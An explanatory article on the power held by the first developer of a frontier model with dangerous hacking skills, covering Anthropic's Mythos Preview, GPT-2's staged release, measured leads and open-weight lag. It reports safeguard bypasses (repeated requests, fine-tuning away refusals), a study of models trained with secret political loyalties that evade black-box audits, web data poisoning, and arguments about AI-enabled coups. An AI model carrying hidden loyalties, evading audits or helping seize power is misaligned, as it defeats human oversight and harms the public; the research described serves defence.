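# First-developer control of frontier models with dangerous capabilities

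## What it means to reach a dangerous capability first

First-developer control is the power an AI company holds when it is the first to train a model that can do serious harm. Until someone else has a comparable model or a government intervenes, the company decides who may use its model, for what purposes and under which safeguards. The fullest case began in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and gave it only to selected organisations. OpenAI's GPT-2, a much milder case, prompted many of the same arguments in 2019.

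A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached. The *first developer* is the first organisation to have a model with a given dangerous capability. Its *lead* is the time until another developer matches that capability.

### Weights, and why their location matters

Frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a *weight*, which training adjusts to improve the network's outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Copying the finished weights takes far less time and hardware. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. They can also train it further, which is how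 people remove the refusals a developer has trained into it.

A company that wants to sell access to a model without giving the model away keeps the weights on its own computers. Users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and they receive only the model's answers. Because every request goes through the company's computers, the company can screen requests, check answers before sending them, keep logs, close accounts or switch the model off.

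*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) describes this arrangement as controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system. The developer has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Serving the model from the cloud helps with both, since users who only exchange messages with a server have little to modify.

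A developer can control every use of its model without understanding every use, and its filters will miss some harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models. An attacker can also split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and ask about each in a separate conversation. The developer can still respond when it discovers a hole in its safeguards, by closing it for all users at once.

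### Which capabilities count as dangerous

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if people misused the model or could not control it. Many developers publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that sets *capability thresholds* and ties stronger safeguards to them.

The first dangerous capability is cyberattack. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can abuse, and an *exploit* is a working method of abusing it. A model that quickly finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits could let criminals or hostile states break into banks or power networks faster than the owners can fix the flaws. Owners can also use such a model to find the flaws first, so withholding it deprives defenders of that help.

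The second dangerous capability is helping people make biological and chemical weapons. A model could guide a novice through obtaining or making a pathogen or toxin and troubleshoot the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It remains uncertain how much this raises the real danger, because an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and considerable manual skill. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that they would.

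Automating AI research causes harm less directly. A model that could do the work of AI researchers would speed up the development of every other capability, perhaps faster than safeguards or outside overseers could follow, even if it never left the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model, gives the company's threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of this, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Developers also now use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so an untrustworthy model could weaken the checks meant to catch it.

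### Four ways to hold a model

*Internal deployment* means that the developer uses the model inside its own organisation, whether or not it later releases it. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Internal use can still be risky. Before giving staff access, Anthropic put the model through a 24-hour review, which it had never done before internal use, because it feared that the model might damage the company's own systems.

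*Restricted access* opens the model to users whom the developer or a government has approved, usually for a limited purpose. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity only.

*General release with safeguards* gives the public access to a model, while the developer relies on trained refusals, filters, monitoring and sometimes identity checks to limit harmful use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026 with a model called Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. The same day, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a model of the same class with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

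With *open weights*, anyone can download the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and defenders depend less on a few suppliers. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so they have a stake in the case for openness, but the framework also states the drawbacks plainly. The developer can no longer see who uses the model, trace abuse to its source, or make anyone install a corrected version.

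A developer can reverse internal deployment, restricted access and general release, because the weights never left its computers. It can drop a partner, tighten a filter or withdraw the model, though it cannot take back an exploit that a user has already obtained. A closed model can be opened later, but nobody can reverse an open-weight release, which is why Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), once the weights are public, there is no way to roll back every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates.

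Theft or a leak has the same effect as a deliberate release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

All this gives an unsure developer a reason to keep a model closed at first. But waiting also has drawbacks, which OpenAI's critics described in 2019.

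### The GPT-2 staged release

At that time AI researchers expected one another to publish their models. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field and describes open sharing as routine, with models spreading around the world as by-products of scientific papers. OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, broke with this custom on 14 February 2019.

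OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field time to talk.

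OpenAI adopted staged release only in May, when it revised its original decision. It would publish larger and larger versions and share the biggest ones privately with partners who studied misuse.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | about a quarter |
| August | 774 million | half |
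| November | 1.5 billion | all of it |

OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and those figures still appear. At each stage, OpenAI openly released the weights of a different size of model, which it could not undo. *Staged release* now usually means giving successively larger groups of people access to a model, with checks or added safeguards between stages. A developer that keeps the weights can stop partway through.

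Other groups' ability to build similar models influenced how quickly OpenAI released GPT-2. In May, OpenAI defended releasing the medium version partly by arguing that many actors could train something similar. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Some of those groups also held back. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with the company and other researchers.

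The partners' studies partly supported the original worries. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written and a human had selected. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and the model produced usable propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

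When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak support for the policy, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies and conceded that it could not know of every threat. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse is also what one would expect if the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI said that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The model is obsolete by the standards of 2026, and the case is of interest for the dispute over who should decide on release, and how.

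CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled at the end of the year that many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a bid for publicity and harmful to scientific openness, while those who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) also reported a largely negative reaction among academics who study language processing, some of whom thought the model was nothing special. Others defended the decision, including The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which pointed to the faked public comments sent to the US communications regulator over net neutrality. Those comments were detected because their wording was nearly identical, and GPT-2 could have varied it at almost no cost.

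Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had rebuilt GPT-2 and published the result, made a more practical complaint in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Cohen argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from similar models, so withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed imitators. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use because others could replicate the work so easily, but that it might be valuable as a precedent.

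The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the most thorough criticism. OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before independent researchers could examine it, and had published a bullet list of dangers instead of a risk assessment. It had also called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF answered that fake text, unlike a software flaw, has no maker who can fix it, and that OpenAI had set no date for ending the secrecy. EFF also doubted that any organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively.

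### What was different in April 2026

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that for seven years after GPT-2 the industry mostly tested its models, added safeguards and released them. Then Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and this time there was evidence beyond a list of fears. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers on its own. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models, found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. Before April 2025 no model could complete them at all. The size of the jump was open to argument, because the test systems had almost no defences and many cybersecurity professors thought the model was about what they had expected. But delay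 could now give software makers time to fix the flaws, which removes EFF's objection to the disclosure analogy. EFF's doubt about a company judging its own work remains, and is perhaps stronger, because Anthropic chose to withhold the model when, by its own account, its safety policy did not require it to.

What the first developer does with such a model and how long its lead lasts are separate questions that are easily confused. The developer's conduct is a matter of judgment and power: whom it gives access, what it keeps for its own use, and who can overrule it. The length of the lead depends largely on rivals, and OpenAI's was short, with several replications within six months. A lead of a few weeks gives a company little opportunity to abuse its position, but it also leaves defenders hardly any time for repairs.

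## How long the first developer stays ahead

It was fairly easy to tell when other groups had rebuilt GPT-2, because OpenAI had published a paper on the design. Rivals have no such description of Mythos Preview, so researchers have to give it and a rival's model the same tests and compare the scores to find out when the rival has caught up.

### Measuring a lead

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark cannot track a lead for long, because models improve until they all score near the maximum. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates the models. For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, so that harder tests can still separate models after the easier ones saturate.

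Most of the fifteen tests measure how well a model builds exploits. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a description of a flaw and earns points as it gains more control, up to being able to run any code. Other tests in the index are simulated company networks that the model has to break through step by step.

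Epoch AI compared each new model with the straight-line trend in index scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the underlying scores come from the developers. Anthropic built and ran one of the four tests on which Mythos Preview gained most.

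A seven-month gap is large because models' hacking abilities are improving quickly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals on hacking tasks and then gave models the same tasks. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models complete with 50% success has doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.3 times as long. The research non-profit METR found a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, which would raise that factor to about 3.2. UK AISI describes METR's figure as close to its own latest cyber estimate.

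### Two versions of the same model

In the spring of 2026, some people compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 and saw hardly any difference. Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement over the gap to testers using two versions that were both called Mythos Preview. One was an early snapshot from inside Anthropic, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The other was the much stronger version that went to Project Glasswing partners in April. Several of the benchmarks used for the comparison were also nearly saturated, which would have hidden a gap even with the stronger version.

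UK AISI's results changed in the same way. Its testers build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and instruct a model to take them over. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first round of tests, in which Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. It never finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, because it got stuck in the office IT section of the network. A newer version that UK AISI tested later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

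These networks are easier targets than most real ones. They have no defenders watching, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also give the model access to the network at the start, which a real attacker would first have to gain. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. Comparing models this way is fair because they are all tested on the same network, but the gap between them might be smaller or larger on a defended one.

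### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit for it, and a model can be far ahead of its rivals at one of these tasks but level with them at the other. Finding a vulnerability might mean reading through a program and spotting a place where it writes more data into memory than it has reserved. Building the exploit then means working out which input will turn that mistake into control of the machine.

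Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills but was more worried about the second, building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they were most concerned by the model's ability, in Anthropic's internal tests, to assemble complete attacks from separate flaws. They give this as a main reason for restricting access. The Cyber-ECI supports them, since it mostly measures exploit-building.

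The sceptics have their best case on finding flaws, where the evidence is weaker. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that the necessary knowledge was already widespread. It doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching for it in millions of lines of code.

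The maintainers of curl, a widely audited code library, had a similar experience. They had reportedly already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined the code. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools. The code may have had few flaws left to find, which would make it a hard test for any new tool but would also suggest that the earlier ones had worked well.

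The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations recorded rose steeply in April and May, when Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly wasted less of people's time. It could often confirm a flaw by exploiting it, so it raised fewer false alarms.

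If that is right, Anthropic's lead was greatest in the skill that attackers need and defenders can partly do without. Defenders without access to Mythos Preview could have made a good start with older models and a large budget.

### From "ahead of trend" to "ahead of a rival"

Epoch AI got its figure of 7 months by comparing Mythos Preview with a line on a graph. Calculating the lead over a real company also requires knowing where that company stands relative to the same line.

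Suppose the trend rises by the same amount every month. A developer exactly on trend would then take until November 2026 to match a model that was 7 months ahead of trend in April 2026. A developer that always runs 3 months ahead of trend, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, would match it in August. If the first developer is *m* months ahead of trend and its rival is *r* months ahead, the lead is *m* − *r*. In this case, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would be 7 − 3 = 4 months, rather than 7.

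With an interval of 3 to 13 months, the developer on trend might catch up at any time from July 2026 to May 2027. For OpenAI, the ends of the two intervals allow anything from no lead to a lead of a year, though both extremes are unlikely. The calculation assumes that a rival improves smoothly, but in practice its scores jump each time it releases a model.

OpenAI was close behind on UK AISI's networks well before August. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, also completed The Last Ones in its best attempt in May. Measured by first completion of that network, the lead was about one month. However, one complete run does not make the two models equal, and only Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower by then.

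A more surprising case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in August with open weights. When Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, it produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily explain that difference. The result calls for caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, although the result also made Anthropic's own lead look shorter. On this test, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview after four months, compared with the seven months expected from the trend.

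GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that its score on Epoch AI's index matched that of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks that each require a long chain of steps, and it completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the firm had seen closed models start to improve in the same way eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 could build single exploits about as well as Mythos Preview but was still worse at carrying out an attack from start to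 finish.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's own models had improved. On Irregular's benchmark, Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of its runs, and two months later Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. A company can therefore stay in first place while others catch up to the capabilities it had earlier. The catching up matters more to the public, because the hacking skills of April 2026 are just as dangerous in other hands whether or not Anthropic has something better.

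### How far behind open-weight models are

When a rival such as OpenAI catches up, it can still restrict access and screen requests, but once an open-weight model catches up, no developer controls the capability. Restrictions on closed models can therefore keep a capability out of general circulation at most until an open-weight model matches it.

UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks that test one skill at a time, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were 4 months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as a model almost 7 months older. The testers consider the second comparison weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's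 V4-Pro sometimes refused a request but complied after the testers repeated it a few times.

In June 2026, the best open model performed like closed models from between November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump that started the debate over who should have Mythos. CAISI, the American government's testing body, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight progress had made the question irrelevant. By the autumn Uren's argument was stronger. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

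In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). GLM-5.3 is about 6 months behind by its index score and less than 6 months behind by its ExploitBench result.

The lag is shorter on general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months since January on Epoch AI's general index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got nearly the same figure from the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly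 available closed model first reached each open model's score. The leading open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was level with a Claude model from 1 September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was level with a Claude model from June.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
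| AISI | Hacking, test networks | up to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | General ability, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability, 3 December | 93 days |
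| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General ability, 3 December | 177 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different end dates. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind the Claude model. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag is smallest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one.

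The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are used for comparison. In a discussion under *How far behind are open models*, DeepSeek V4-Pro is 5 months behind if matched to a group of closed models from November 2025, but 8 to 9 months behind if matched to the older Grok 4 or GPT-5-Pro. Public test scores can also mislead, because a model's training data may have included the questions or similar ones. Irregular found a clear case of this when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. This also inflates closed models' scores, though perhaps not by the same amount.

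Saturated tests also make the gap look smaller than it is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, but Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. On ExploitBench, which was not yet saturated, GLM-5.3 came third behind the same two models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by splitting the years since 2022 into eras and judging each by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

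### What shortens a lead

A follower can train its model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. This is cheap and requires no access to the leader's weights. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were using distillation illicitly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Restricting access gives some protection, because a few dozen known partners receive far fewer answers that could be copied than millions of customers would. When a request to its public model Fable 5 looks like distillation, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model.

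Copying probably does not explain most of the catching up. In *Kimi K3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert credits Moonshot with scaling up methods that the whole field knows, from data and algorithms to practice environments. He thinks Kimi K3 cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months. Z.ai did not need Mythos Preview's answers to improve GLM-5.3's hacking either. It had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, where a computer can check whether an attack has worked. Once one company has shown that such training works, others know to invest in it.

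People who change employers bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an April 2026 newsletter that considers talent and distillation as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to keep up. The number of weeks a departing researcher saves a competitor is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

Computing power can also make up for a weaker model. Models do better at hacking when they can use more tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the firm's estimated doubling time for task length, that gain equals about ten months of progress. Open models are cheap enough to make this practical. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its test networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and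 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models they resembled. A leader can buy more tokens too, but an attacker only needs enough to break into a particular target.

Attackers who want to run a model on their own machines, where no hosting company can see what they do, are further behind. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below.

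### What could lengthen it

If a model could do much of the work of AI researchers, its owner might increase its lead over everyone else. Anthropic's threshold is a pace of two years of progress in one. At that pace, a leader that starts 7 months ahead of trend gains another month every month, so it is 19 months ahead after a year. A lead that long would greatly change what the owner could do with its model. But rivals also use AI in their research, so the lead over them grows only by the difference in speed.

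A more immediate possibility is that secrecy hides part of the lead. Nearly all the estimates above count from a model's release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5. Adding those days to Amazon Ergo's 177 gives a lag of about nine months. That is probably too high, since the February version was weaker, but the choice of starting date clearly makes a large difference to the estimate.

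Developers are also restricting or delaying access to more of their finished models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November OpenAI gave only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Even Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. RedMonk found that developers of open models are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

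If a company keeps its best model internal, rivals cannot copy the model's answers or see proof that the method behind it works. Outsiders cannot test the model either, so published scores would not show whether the company is a month or a year ahead.

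## What the holder could do with an exclusive model

If one company has a powerful model to itself, its executives could use the model to gain power over other people. So could a few employees with unusual access, or a government that gives the company orders. There is no public evidence that anyone at a leading developer has tried this. The concern is based on arguments about what stronger models would make possible, and researchers have only recently begun to test parts of those arguments.

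### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could go on to rule the world. It would need what he called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority in technology and other resources great enough for complete world domination. How much superiority is enough depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, gives the example of a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner has to be safe from attack afterwards.

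Bostrom argues that whether one project completes the *takeoff*, the rise from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it, before its rivals begin depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts days, a project that is a few months ahead will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy, buy or steal the leader's methods, and several projects will probably advance together. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

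The leader must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. It is doubtful that it could have, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived enormous losses. Bostrom thought that moral limits, doubt and internal disagreement might restrain a human organisation more than a machine with a single goal.

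World domination would be very hard to achieve, but people who controlled a model could do great harm without it. They might take over one country or corrupt its government.

### How AI could replace accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must keep government offices running, and workers must keep turning up. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

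Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. They reason that if AI systems can do the jobs of soldiers, officials and engineers, and those systems obey one person, that person no longer has to persuade anybody. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, also discusses the argument in an interview on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

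A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems openly loyal to that leader alone. Legislators and courts could object, but their objections would have less and less effect as the systems replaced the soldiers and officials who might have acted on them.

The model could also have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to work normally while covertly advancing someone's interests, such as those of the chief executive of the company that trained it. Such a model could pass an army's tests and act only once the army depended on it. If it also helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

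Davidson and colleagues' remaining concern is that a few people in a company or government might be the only users of a model that beats human experts at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. In effect, they would have a huge staff that never resigns. Developers often keep versions of their models for testing that haven't been trained to refuse requests, so an insider might not have to get around the safeguards that apply to customers.

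Company leaders planning a coup would control the model's training but have no army or legal authority. A head of state has both but would need the company's cooperation, or control over it, to shape the model. Either would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup. A plotter who hands the work to machines and pushes aside the people who could check them makes it easier for an untrustworthy model to take power for itself.

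### Testing for secret loyalties

Secret loyalties are the part of the argument that researchers can most easily test now. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. In other conversations it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant. The training data included many examples of the model refusing because the user did not hold such views or the politician was a different one.

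The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger then tried to discover it through conversation alone, which is called black-box auditing. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew which kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 3 to 5 of 30 attempts. For versions whose loyalty training was diluted with ordinary conversations, they exposed it in at most one of 30.

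Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model that read samples of the conversations could pick out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as their share fell.

These were small models with a crude loyalty, and they did no planning. The failed audits are still worrying because outside testers can often examine a model only by talking to it. Testers who suspect a company's leadership have an advantage over Lamerton and Roger's uninformed auditors, because they can test for loyalty to each of the few likely beneficiaries. They would have more trouble inspecting the data, because the people under suspicion may control access to it.

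*AI Integrity* (2026) discusses a more dangerous kind of loyalty, in which a model schemes for its master across many situations without needing a trigger. According to the paper, current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to do this, but may soon gain them. Outsiders can plant simple hidden behaviours by putting poisoned text on the public web for developers to collect. It is unclear whether they could create a scheming loyalty this way, because that may require precise changes to the model. If so, the developer's own staff are best placed to make them.

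### The proposed countermeasures

Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against helping anyone seize power and to apply those rules to their own executives. A model should refuse requests for such help whether they come from inside the company or from customers. If the company needs a version without refusals, it should give only a few people access, for a stated purpose, and log what they do. Governments should require their AI systems to follow the law and should not let one official control them personally.

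Rules are of little use if one person can quietly change the model. The proposals therefore include audits for secret loyalties, security strong enough to stop senior staff from tampering with training, and outside oversight of the whole project.

Under the last group of proposals, developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. Governments would buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that one company's model with a hidden loyalty could not control all of that work.

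The usual reason to restrict a dangerous model, such as one capable of hacking, is that each additional user might misuse it or let it leak. But restricting access also increases the developer's own advantage. Project Glasswing was a compromise in which outsiders could use Mythos Preview, but Anthropic controlled who got access.

Some outside oversight already exists. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied whether AI agents could start running without human knowledge, which is a different problem from an executive giving them improper orders. Anthropic has since announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that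 of its own risk teams. That would come closer to what Davidson and colleagues ask for, if the evaluators may also examine how the leadership uses the models.

### How AI research could compound a lead

The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on until humans were left far behind. If this happened inside one company, a modest lead might become the kind of decisive strategic advantage Bostrom described.

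Anthropic estimated in its September post that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude leads a task (AL4) if it can do most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

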